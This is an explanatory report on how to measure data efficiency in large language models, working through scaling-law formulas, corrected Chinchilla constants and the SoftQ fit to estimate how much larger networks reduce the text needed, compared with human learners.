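# Are machines catching up with people in data efficiency? How to measure what larger networks and better training methods contribute

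## What it means to learn more from less data

Data efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The learners in this report are mostly large language models, neural networks that companies train to predict text. They use far more text than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person is exposed to about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for the largest models. This difference could shrink as networks grow, because larger networks need fewer examples to reach a given performance, and as training methods keep improving.

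Developers also have a practical reason to care. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent, while the computing power used to train on it grows fourfold.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, short strings of characters that may be a whole word or part of one. OpenAI estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word. The ratio was similar for the web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. The ratio varies with the language and the method of splitting text into tokens.

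At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability. The network's size, N, is its number of parameters. The loss measures the network's error on text outside its training set, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each correct token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 5 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14 per cent. Some papers use other units, such as bits per byte, so readers cannot compare their losses directly.

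Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Kaplan and colleagues count about two operations per parameter to predict one token, and twice as many again to work out the adjustment. That makes six in all:

compute ≈ 6 × N × tokens processed

For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³, so the rule is accurate enough for comparing training runs whose operation counts differ by a factor of two or more.

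The number of tokens processed can exceed the number of unique tokens, because a training run can go over the same text several times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, write U for the number of unique tokens and R for the number of epochs, or full passes, so the run processes RU tokens and takes 6NRU operations. Ten passes over 100 million tokens take as much compute as one pass over a billion, but the network has only 100 million tokens of text to learn from. Data efficiency concerns unique tokens, and D stands for the number of them from here on.

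Loss falls with data along a power law: multiplying the data by some factor always divides the loss by a matching factor, wherever one starts. For large networks with limited text, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as D to the power −0.095. Doubling the text therefore lowers the loss by about 6 per cent, and halving the loss takes roughly 1,500 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula with a floor:

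L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to many training runs. In this form, only the part of the loss above E shrinks by power laws, which matters a lot once losses come near E.

### Measuring a gain as a ratio of data

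*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes a gain in data efficiency as a shift of the curve that relates data to performance. One can read the shift upwards, as better performance from the same data, or sideways, as less data for the same performance. The sideways reading gives a ratio that is easy to interpret. If the new method reaches a certain loss with D tokens and the old method needs D′ tokens to reach the same loss, Kim and colleagues report the gain as D′/D. A ratio of 2 means that the new method needs half as much data as the old one.

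A difference in loss is a poor measure of data efficiency. If the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the amount of data, cutting that gap by 16 per cent is equivalent to doubling the data, which few readers would guess. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also criticizes the use of raw losses and describes a procedure for comparing many methods at once. The experimenter chooses one reference method, fits a power law to its loss, and calculates how many tokens it would need to match the loss of each other method. Dividing one of these token counts by another then compares the data efficiency of two methods.

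Two invented learning curves show how the ratio behaves. Let x be the amount of text in hundreds of millions of tokens, and let both methods have a floor of 2.0:

- old method: L = 2 + 2/x^(1/4)
- new method: L = 2 + 2/x^(1/3)

At 100 million tokens, both methods have a loss of 4.0. Reaching 3.0 means halving the distance above the floor of 2.0, which takes 2⁴ = 16 times the data with the old method and 2³ = 8 times with the new one. Reaching 2.5 means cutting the original distance to a quarter, which takes 4⁴ = 256 times the data with the old method and 4³ = 64 times with the new one. Now suppose somebody tunes the old method's settings properly and finds that it needs half as much data to reach each loss.

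| Target loss | Old method | New method | D′/D | Old method, tuned | D′/D against the tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 100 million | 100 million | 1 | 50 million | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 1.6 billion | 800 million | 2 | 800 million | 1 |
| 2.5 | 25.6 billion | 6.4 billion | 4 | 12.8 billion | 2 |

Depending on the target loss, the new method leaves data efficiency unchanged, doubles it or quadruples it. Compared with the tuned baseline, it needs more data to reach a loss of 4.0 and the same amount to reach 3.0. All six ratios are correct, so a claim that a method is "four times as data-efficient" means little without the target and the baseline.

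If the two curves share the same floor and the same exponent, the ratio doesn't depend on the target and is the same at every amount of data. Kim and colleagues think their methods come close to this. They fitted curves to three training recipes at four data sizes, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and got exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors between 1.89 and 1.96. They therefore expect their gains to persist with more data, though they describe the fits as noisy. Four points are not many for locating a floor, and small differences between floors matter more as the loss approaches them. If the new method's floor were lower, its loss would fall below the old method's floor once it had enough data. No amount of data would then let the old method match it, so D′ would be infinite.

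Measuring a new method's data efficiency requires a fair baseline. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, examined researchers' claims that several new methods for learning Atari video games needed much less play than DQN, the standard algorithm of the time. When Kielak let DQN adjust its parameters more often for each sample of play, it did as well as or better than a recent competing method, often with a fraction of the computation. The new methods had beaten the original baseline simply because they made more adjustments per sample.

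The data-efficiency gain reported for a recipe depends on the baseline and on how far the results are extrapolated. The best recipe of Kim and colleagues trains several networks separately and averages their predictions. They estimate that at 200 million tokens it is 5.17 times as data-efficient as standard training. The gain is only a little over twofold compared with their intermediate recipe, a single network with retuned settings and a much stronger penalty on large parameter values. The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size. The best set they actually trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as standard training. The 3.75 figure is the safest to quote because it needs the least extrapolation.

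### Data efficiency is not compute efficiency

A learner is more compute-efficient when it needs less calculation to reach a given performance, regardless of how much data it uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which a new method can cut the old method's compute and still match its performance. The paper treats this factor as varying with the scale of training, so the caution about targets applies here too.

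A single change can make training more compute-efficient but less data-efficient, though people often confuse the two. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and almost five times as many tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, so it used compute better, but their formula implies that it used data less efficiently. In that formula, a network of 70 billion parameters has a larger loss penalty for its size than one of 280 billion. To reach Gopher's loss, it therefore needs a smaller data penalty, which takes more than Gopher's 300 billion tokens. At that loss, with Gopher's recipe as the old method, D′/D is below 1.

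In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) used only 100 million unique tokens. For a single pass over that much text, the compute-optimal network (the size that gives the lowest loss for the compute spent) has about 7 million parameters. They trained 93 models with more parameters and more passes, and the best of them cut the loss by more than half. This was a large gain in data efficiency, since the text was the same, but it took about 7,000 times the compute. Where fresh text was available, a single pass over it consistently gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, so heavy reuse of a small text is a poor choice when compute is scarce and text is plentiful.

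*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out that which kind of efficiency a developer should pursue depends on what is scarce. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) describes two extremes: compute-optimal training, where the supply of text grows freely with compute, and data-optimal training, where the text is fixed and compute can grow without limit. The comparison with people is closer to the data-optimal extreme, because a childhood supplies a limited amount of language and the question is how much a learner can learn from it.

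Some changes reduce both the data and the compute that training needs. A 2026 LessWrong forum post, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, cites an experiment in which a short preliminary round of training on artificial patterns gave a language model lower error and let it learn 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. However, the post argues that such improvements will run out and that developers will increasingly have to use more compute to save data. This forecast is based on a handful of examples, but if it holds, we can't infer much from falling compute needs about how fast data needs are falling.

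### Three sources of gain

A new model may need less data than an old one because of its size, what it learned earlier, or how its developers trained it. The effects of these factors differ enough that researchers have to measure each one separately.

Making the network larger is the best-documented way to learn more from less data. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reach the same loss with fewer tokens under otherwise similar training. Saving data this way takes more hardware but no new idea.

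Knowledge carried over from earlier training acts more like extra data. Tucker and colleagues model it by adding a fixed quantity c to the d tokens available for the new task, which makes the gain (d + c)/d. If earlier training is worth a billion tokens, the gain is elevenfold with 100 million tokens for the new task, but only 1.1-fold with 10 billion. Whether this counts as data efficiency depends partly on which data are included. Tucker and colleagues do count it, since the new task needs less data, but the earlier training also used data. The same problem arises with human learners. The LessWrong post objects to comparing a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with training a self-driving car from scratch, because the teenager already has nearly two decades of experience of the physical world.

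In the simplest case, better methods multiply the value of every token by a constant, so the proportional gain is the same for large and small datasets. Kim and colleagues' fits suggest roughly this kind of gain. If a measurement combines this constant with the fixed bonus from earlier training, the result will be accurate for one amount of data but misleading for others.

Opinions differ on how much of the progress comes from better methods. Patel doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years, and thinks AI systems have improved mainly because companies train them on more and better data. The LessWrong post attributes most of the gap between models and people to prior knowledge, brain size and forms of learning that developers have not yet applied to language models, and it predicts further gains from better methods. Newer models are trained on more text, but they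 also perform better, so the growth in training data doesn't show whether methods have become more data-efficient. Measuring that requires comparing how much data older and newer methods need to reach the same performance.

The question is whether larger networks, carried-over knowledge and better methods are narrowing the gap with human learners, and by what factor each year. That yearly factor has the same weaknesses as the ratio it is calculated from. If two years separated the old and new methods in the invented example, the untuned comparison would show data efficiency improving by a factor of 2 a year at a loss of 2.5, but only 1.4 a year at a loss of 3.0.

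## Measuring how much more a larger network learns from each token

Size is easier to study on its own than carried-over knowledge or better methods, because an experimenter can change it while keeping the text and the training method the same. Kaplan and colleagues did this with transformers, the kind of network behind most of today's language models. They trained networks with between about a thousand and a billion parameters and plotted each network's loss against the number of tokens it had processed. The smallest network that could reach a given loss needed almost 100 times as many tokens as a very large one.

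Some of those tokens were repeats. A standard run had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, but the training text contained only about 22 billion, so a full run went through it about six times. Kaplan and colleagues saw no overfitting (memorizing the training text and doing worse on new text), except possibly in their largest networks, so the repeats probably didn't distort the comparison much. Still, each curve measures data efficiency directly only for the first 22 billion tokens, before the text repeats.

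### Solving for the data that each size needs

A fitted formula extends the comparison to sizes and losses that nobody has tried. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 networks and published these constants for their formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Subtracting the floor of 1.69 and a network's size penalty from a target loss gives the largest data penalty the network can have and still reach the target. Solving for D then gives the number of training tokens it needs. For example, a network of 10 billion parameters has a size penalty of 406.4/(10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.1618. A target loss of 2.2 leaves 2.2 − 1.69 − 0.1618 = 0.3482 for the data penalty, so D = (410.7/0.3482)^(1/0.28), or about 93 billion tokens. The last column of the table uses the rule that compute is 6 × N × tokens.

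| Parameters | Size penalty | Left for data penalty | Tokens needed for a loss of 2.2 | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 0.156 | 1.6 trillion | 9.9 × 10²¹ |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 0.348 | 93 billion | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 0.436 | 42 billion | 2.5 × 10²² |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 0.476 | 31 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ |

The first tenfold increase in size cuts the data requirement 18-fold, the next 2.2-fold and the last 1.4-fold. The reductions shrink because the size penalty is already small at 100 billion parameters, and even an infinitely large network would need about 24 billion tokens. Going from 10 billion parameters to a trillion cuts the data requirement by two thirds and takes about 33 times the compute.

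Making a network larger saves more data when the target loss is lower. To reach a loss of 2.0, the formula predicts that a network with 100 billion parameters needs 374 billion tokens and one with a trillion parameters needs 214 billion. The ratio is 1.75, compared with 1.4 for the easier target.

Most of the table is extrapolation. The experiments covered networks of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and datasets of 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so only the row for 10 billion parameters lies inside the tested range.

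### The corrected constants

The published constants are also slightly wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance of size and data in two more direct ways, and both pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size. Their fitted formula implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, worked out why. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their own fit is

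L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the direct estimates. The software behind the original fit had stopped searching for better constants too early, as the original team confirmed. Rounding made things worse. The paper printed the data exponent as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

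Here is the loss-2.2 calculation again with all three sets of constants:

| Parameters | Published constants | Published constants before rounding | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 26.5 trillion |
| 10 billion | 93 billion | 65 billion | 72 billion |
| 100 billion | 42 billion | 29 billion | 29 billion |
| 1 trillion | 31 billion | 21 billion | 21 billion |

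The corrected constants lower the token counts for the larger networks by up to a third but barely change the ratios between them. Going from 100 billion parameters to a trillion cuts the tokens needed by a factor of about 1.4 with either set of constants, and going from 10 billion to 100 billion cuts them by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5. But going from 1 billion to 10 billion cuts them by a factor of 18 with the published constants and 367 with the corrected ones.

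### Small networks near their limit

The factor is so large because a network of a billion parameters can barely reach a loss of 2.2. In the corrected fit, the floor and the network's size penalty add up to 2.174, which leaves only 0.026 for the data penalty. An error of 0.01 in the loss, roughly the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read the chart's colours, would multiply the estimate of 26.5 trillion tokens by almost four or cut it by more than half. The same error would change the estimate for 100 billion parameters by less than 10 per cent. The standard error of the floor alone is 0.03, so the fit can't establish that a billion parameters are enough to reach 2.2.

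Developers often train small networks far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do so because a small model takes little compute to run once trained. But late in such a run the loss is almost flat, so an analyst can make the advantage of size look arbitrarily large by picking a target loss close to the small network's limit. The almost 100-fold saving that Kaplan and colleagues reported has this weakness, because the smallest network that can reach a given loss is close to its limit there. A fairer comparison uses a target that both networks reach while their losses are still falling steadily.

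Comparing token counts from a table of compute-optimal runs produces the opposite error. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 20 billion tokens for a network of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one of 10 billion. The larger network gets more text because it is trained to a lower loss, so the two counts don't show how much data each network needs to reach the same loss.

### Unfinished schedules and the advice on compute

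The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the network's parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, on a schedule they fix in advance, and the smaller steps near the end help reduce the loss. A loss measured in the middle of a run is therefore higher than the network would have reached on the same tokens with a schedule that ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss was clearly higher when the schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the run.

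Mid-run losses tend to understate the advantage of size, because a larger network reaches the target loss earlier, when its learning rate is still high. Suppose that with proper schedules a small network needs 100 billion tokens and a large one 20 billion, a ratio of 5. If the experimenter trains both on a schedule of 100 billion tokens, the small network's figure is right, but the large one might not reach the target until 30 billion. The ratio then falls to 3.3. Avoiding this error requires a separate run, with its own schedule, for every amount of data, which takes a lot of compute.

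Unfinished schedules also help to explain a disagreement about how to divide a compute budget between network size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the network about 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They argue that the earlier work underestimated what short runs could achieve because it used one schedule length for every network. The underestimate was largest at small budgets, where runs stop earliest, so the best size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

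The earlier networks were also smaller, many of them below 100 million parameters, and the best balance shifts somewhat with scale. Later analyses cited in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) add further causes, including how each team counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a very small network. In a direct test with 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a network of 2.8 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and one of 4.7 billion, close to the earlier one. The smaller network ended with the lower loss.

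Both teams agree that larger networks need less data to reach the same loss, and disagree only about when the saving justifies the extra compute. According to the corrected fit, the compute-optimal way to reach a loss of 2.2 is to train a network of about 5.6 billion parameters on 117 billion tokens. A network of 100 billion parameters would need only a quarter of that text, but 4.4 times the compute.

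### Different batch sizes

A network processes a batch of text before each adjustment of its parameters. Large batches let developers spread the work over more machines, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch adds little. Kaplan and colleagues describe the cost in data with a simple rule:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size/critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens. This size depends on the target loss and not directly on the size of the network. In the experiments, it was about 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3.0. At that loss, training with a batch of half a million tokens would take 1.5 times the minimum, and training with a batch of 4 million would take almost five times the minimum.

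Comparing a small network trained with the smaller batch to a large network trained with the larger one understates the advantage of size by a factor of about three. Batch sizes do differ in practice, as when DeepMind trained Gopher with batches of 3 million to 6 million tokens, twice as large as those for Chinchilla. The almost 100-fold saving assumes batches far below the critical size for every network, so a developer who trains with large batches shouldn't expect to reproduce the token counts it is based on.

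### Why size might help

The simplest explanation is that a larger network has more capacity, so it can approximate the best possible predictor more closely. Hoffmann and colleagues derive their size penalty from this idea. Theory for networks with two layers suggests that the penalty should shrink as N to the power −0.5. The measured exponent is −0.34, so the penalty does shrink as networks grow, but more slowly than the theory predicts.

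Capacity alone doesn't mean that a larger network learns more from each token. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the data penalty is the same for every size, so an extra billion tokens lowers the loss of a small network by exactly as much as that of a large one. The large network needs less text only because it has less loss to remove. Kaplan and colleagues used a different formula, in which a and b are constants:

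L = [(a/N)^0.74 + b/D]^0.103

In this formula, the size and data terms are added inside the same bracket, which is raised to a power below 1. A given cut in b/D therefore lowers the loss more when the size term is small, so a larger network gains more from each extra token.

The evidence leans towards the second picture. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) compared networks that differed in width, the number of units in each layer. Early in training on fresh data, sufficiently wide networks had identical loss curves, and in language modelling the narrower ones fell behind later. Kaplan-style coupling would produce this pattern because b/D dominates the bracket when data are scarce. Under the additive formula, the gap between sizes would be constant from the start, but the comparison is loose because that formula describes finished runs. *Skaling*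 (2026) tests a coupled formula on finished runs. On one large collection, the coupled formula cut the error in predicting larger networks by about two thirds, and the error in predicting longer training by more than half, compared with the Chinchilla formula. The two formulas were about equally accurate for the most distant predictions, so the choice of formula still adds uncertainty to estimates for trillion-parameter networks.

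Larger networks may also depend less on their random starting values. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* found that the variation these values add to a network's output is inversely proportional to the network's width. Averaging the predictions of several narrow networks also removes this variation, but the averaged predictions were still worse than those of a single wide network. Reduced variation therefore explains only part of the wide network's advantage.

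Another proposal is that a network with more units is more likely to start with some that already respond to something useful. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) supports this with theory and experiments. In every training setting tested, wider networks needed fewer examples, and at some dataset sizes widening the network raised the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The theory concerns idealized algorithms, and neither it nor the experiments are precise enough to predict how quickly the data requirement falls as width grows.

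Extra width can also make a network adjust faster. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) analyses simplified networks in which widening the network sometimes raises the effective learning rate proportionally more than it raises compute. This depends on the data, and in some cases the narrowest network is best. Faster learning may therefore be part of why larger language models learn more from each token, but the analysis does not show how much it contributes.

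Explanations based on width are hard to reconcile with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the shape of a network hardly matters if the total number of parameters stays the same. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. If width itself were the main cause, the wide network should have done clearly better. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger networks made better use of the first few tokens of a passage, which suggests that larger networks recognize patterns from less context. This describes what larger networks can do more than it explains why they need less training, and the researchers admit that they have no solid theory for any of their scaling laws.

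### Size in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve language models by reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Data are now problems instead of tokens of text. The most direct evidence on size comes from Tan and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on a set of over 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share of 500 other problems that each model got wrong, and found that this error rate fell as a power law in the number of training problems:

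error rate = constant × D^(−k)

The exponent k was larger for larger networks. Small differences in k have large effects. Halving the error rate would take 1,024 times as many problems if k were 0.1, but only 32 times as many if it were 0.2.

The gains flattened out beyond 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues describe this with the exponent k = K/(1 + N₀/N), where N is the number of parameters and K is the highest exponent any network can reach. A network of N₀ parameters has half that exponent, and one of 9N₀ has 90 per cent of it. With constants fitted to the models of up to 32 billion parameters, the formula predicted the 72-billion-parameter model well, and Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters followed a formula of the same form. But the evidence for the flattening comes from very few large models, none above 72 billion parameters.

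These curves are harder to convert into a ratio of data than pretraining curves are. The larger models made fewer errors before reinforcement learning began, so a large model may already have passed a target that a small one needs thousands of problems to reach. A fair target has to lie below both starting error rates. Even then, the large model starts with more knowledge from pretraining, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that knowledge from that of size. The number of different problems is also a loose measure of how much data a model needs, because Tan and colleagues could repeat problems up to 25 times without significant harm when they held the total amount of practice constant.

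The benefits were also narrow. Training on mathematics brought only marginal gains in programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

A second result supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tests a reinforcement-learning method in which a model's own checking helps filter out errors. The chance that at least one of several attempts was correct rose more clearly in models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. In models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion, it rose on two tests and fell slightly on two others. The paper attributes the difference to the larger models' better checking, which gives them cleaner feedback to learn from. It compares how much the models improved but doesn't measure how many problems each would need to reach the same score.

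## How much data size alone can save

The brain's size might explain why people learn from so little data. This explanation assumes that larger networks need less data for the same performance, that a synapse (a connection between two neurons) is equivalent to about one parameter, and that the trend seen in small networks continues up to the size of a brain. If all three assumptions hold, a network as large as the brain should learn about as efficiently as a person.

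The LessWrong post puts the brain at about 150 trillion synapses and repeats a rumour that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, has 10 trillion parameters. That would make the brain about 15 times as large. The post also suggests that brains might be larger than a developer would choose because a lifetime supplies little data, which makes extra capacity more useful. It treats size as one of several causes of the gap in data efficiency.

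In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the brain's larger size alone can't explain why people need thousands to millions of times less data than current models. He counts 100 trillion synapses against roughly 5 trillion parameters, a factor of 20, but says that even an infinitely large network would cut the data requirement only about tenfold.

### The saving from infinite size

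Patel gives this figure without the working, which takes only a few lines. He starts from a compute-optimal network and uses the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the loss is a floor plus a size penalty A/Nᵅ and a data penalty B/Dᵝ. At the compute-optimal point, 1 per cent more parameters must lower the loss by as much as 1 per cent more data. Otherwise the developer could do better by moving compute from one to the other. One per cent more parameters removes about α per cent of the size penalty, and one per cent more data removes about β per cent of the data penalty, so

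α × size penalty = β × data penalty

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty. An infinitely large network has no size penalty, so its data penalty can be 1 + β/α times as large for the same loss. Because the data penalty changes as D to the power −β, the network can reduce its data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, the factor is about 8.5. With the corrected exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.3478 and 0.3658, it is 7.1. Moving each corrected exponent by its standard error of 0.02 gives factors between 6.4 and 8.0. The factor doesn't depend on the floor or the constants A and B, so it is the same for compute-optimal networks of every size. For example, the corrected fit's compute-optimal network for a loss of 2.2 uses 117 billion tokens, and an infinitely large network would need about 16 billion to reach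 the same loss.

A brain-sized network would save less than an infinite one. The same reasoning gives these savings for finite increases in size, again from a compute-optimal start:

| Increase in size | Data saving, published constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 20-fold | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 100-fold | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 7.3-fold | 6.3-fold |
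| Infinite | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

If today's largest models are close to compute-optimal, growing them 15- or 20-fold to match the brain's size would cut the data they need to about a quarter. That reduction would help a developer who is short of text, but it is tiny compared with the factor of thousands that separates models from people in data efficiency.

The data saving depends little on how many parameters a synapse is worth. The LessWrong post counts each synapse as one parameter and calls this probably conservative, because an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. But it adds that much of the neuron's complexity may do nothing useful, just as engineers need 22 parameters to describe the physics of a transistor that serves as a simple switch. If each synapse were worth a thousand parameters, which would make the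 brain 20,000 times as large as Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model, the saving would rise only from 4.1-fold to 6.8-fold.

### Starting from other networks

The limit of seven or eight applies only to compute-optimal networks. In general, an infinitely large network cuts the text needed by a factor of (1 + size penalty/data penalty)^(1/β). This factor grows as the original network is trained on more text for its size. With the published constants and a target loss of 2.2, replacing the billion-parameter network with an infinitely large one cuts the text nearly 70-fold, from 1.6 trillion tokens to 24 billion. The corrected constants give about 1,600-fold, but this is very uncertain because the target is so close to the lowest loss the small network can reach.

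The table uses the corrected constants for two real models and an invented one with ten times the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

| Starting network | Training tokens | Greatest saving | Tokens an infinitely large network would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters | 300 billion | 2.4-fold | 124 billion |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 7.4-fold | 188 billion |
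| Invented, 100 billion parameters | 20 trillion | 32-fold | 635 billion |

A large saving in the third column mostly reflects how much text the original network used to make up for its small size. The last column is more useful for comparing networks with people. Even to match Gopher, a model from 2021, an infinitely large network would need about 600 times the 200 million tokens in Patel's estimate for a person.

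The brain-size argument is stronger where something other than compute keeps the network small. The LessWrong post applies it to self-driving cars, where the network has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. A network that small, trained on an enormous amount of driving, could be close to the best performance its size allows, and a larger one might then need far less data to match it. The post assumes that driving follows a scaling law like the one for text, but has no fitted curve for driving to support this.

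### Do size and data add separately?

Patel's calculation assumes that the size penalty and the data penalty are independent. Hoffmann and colleagues made the same assumption when they chose their formula. They took the data penalty to reflect how quickly training converges on a good solution, and theory suggests that this speed need not depend on the number of parameters.

Xu, Wu and colleagues tested the assumption with scarce text in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). They trained networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens. For each of the 20 combinations of network size and amount of text, they searched for the number of passes, the learning rate and the penalty on large parameter values that gave the lowest loss. This is closer to the human case than training with a single pass, because it measures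 how much a network can learn from a fixed body of text.

The additive formula, fitted to these runs, predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.35 for every network size. In the experiment, larger networks gained more, because small networks can't make full use of the extra text. A curve that fits the results closely gives a drop of 0.26 for the smallest network and 0.44 for the largest.

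The closer curve comes from a formula that Xu and colleagues call SoftQ. It is based on the idea that a language model learns many separate skills, some needed often and others rarely. With plenty of text, the number of skills it can learn grows in proportion to its parameters. With plenty of parameters, it grows a little more slowly than the amount of text, because the remaining skills turn up less and less often. SoftQ combines the two limits so that the tighter one has more influence:

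L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of unique tokens, and ρ sets how abruptly one limit takes over from the other. With N and U in billions, the fitted version is

L = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.796 + 92.4/U^0.697)^0.179

SoftQ and the additive formula each have five fitted constants. SoftQ's typical error (the root mean square) on the 20 results was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the additive formula. When Xu and colleagues fitted both to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the results at 400 million tokens, the error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for the additive formula. SoftQ also did better on the separate set of runs by Kim and colleagues, with an error of 0.008 compared with 0.040. The additive formula seems clearly wrong for small datasets, at least when training is tuned this way.

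### What SoftQ does to the limit

SoftQ puts no limit on compute, so it has no compute-optimal network. The earlier derivation still works if it uses the nearest equivalent, a balanced network, in which 1 per cent more parameters helps as much as 1 per cent more text. The outer exponent does not affect the saving, because two networks with the same sum inside the bracket have the same loss. The greatest saving is a factor of (1 + q/p)^(1/q), where p is the exponent of N inside the bracket and q is the exponent of U. With p = 0.796 and q = 0.697, this is about 2.5.

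For a balanced start, SoftQ gives a limit of 2.5, lower than the 4.6 from the additive formula fitted to the same runs. Removing the size term in SoftQ lets the data term grow 1.88-fold, which corresponds to cutting the text 2.5-fold. In the additive formula, the data term can grow only 1.57-fold, but it responds so weakly to the amount of text that this growth requires a 4.6-fold cut.

The largest network that Xu and colleagues trained, with 1.4 billion parameters, could achieve most of this saving. According to SoftQ, a network of about 180 million parameters is balanced with 400 million tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter network would need about 190 million tokens to match it, and an infinitely large network would need about 160 million. The estimate of a 2.5-fold saving therefore involves little extrapolation.

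Several fits give the following limits for a balanced start. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, p is 0.74 and q is 1.

| Formula | Runs used for the fit | Greatest saving |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, published constants | Hoffmann and colleagues | 8.5-fold |
| Additive, corrected constants | Hoffmann and colleagues | 7.1-fold |
| Additive | Xu and colleagues | 4.6-fold |
| SoftQ | Xu and colleagues | 2.5-fold |
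| Additive | Kim and colleagues | 2.1-fold |
| SoftQ | Kim and colleagues | 1.7-fold |
| Coupled | Kaplan and colleagues | 2.4-fold |

So Patel's premise is doubtful, but correcting it strengthens his conclusion.

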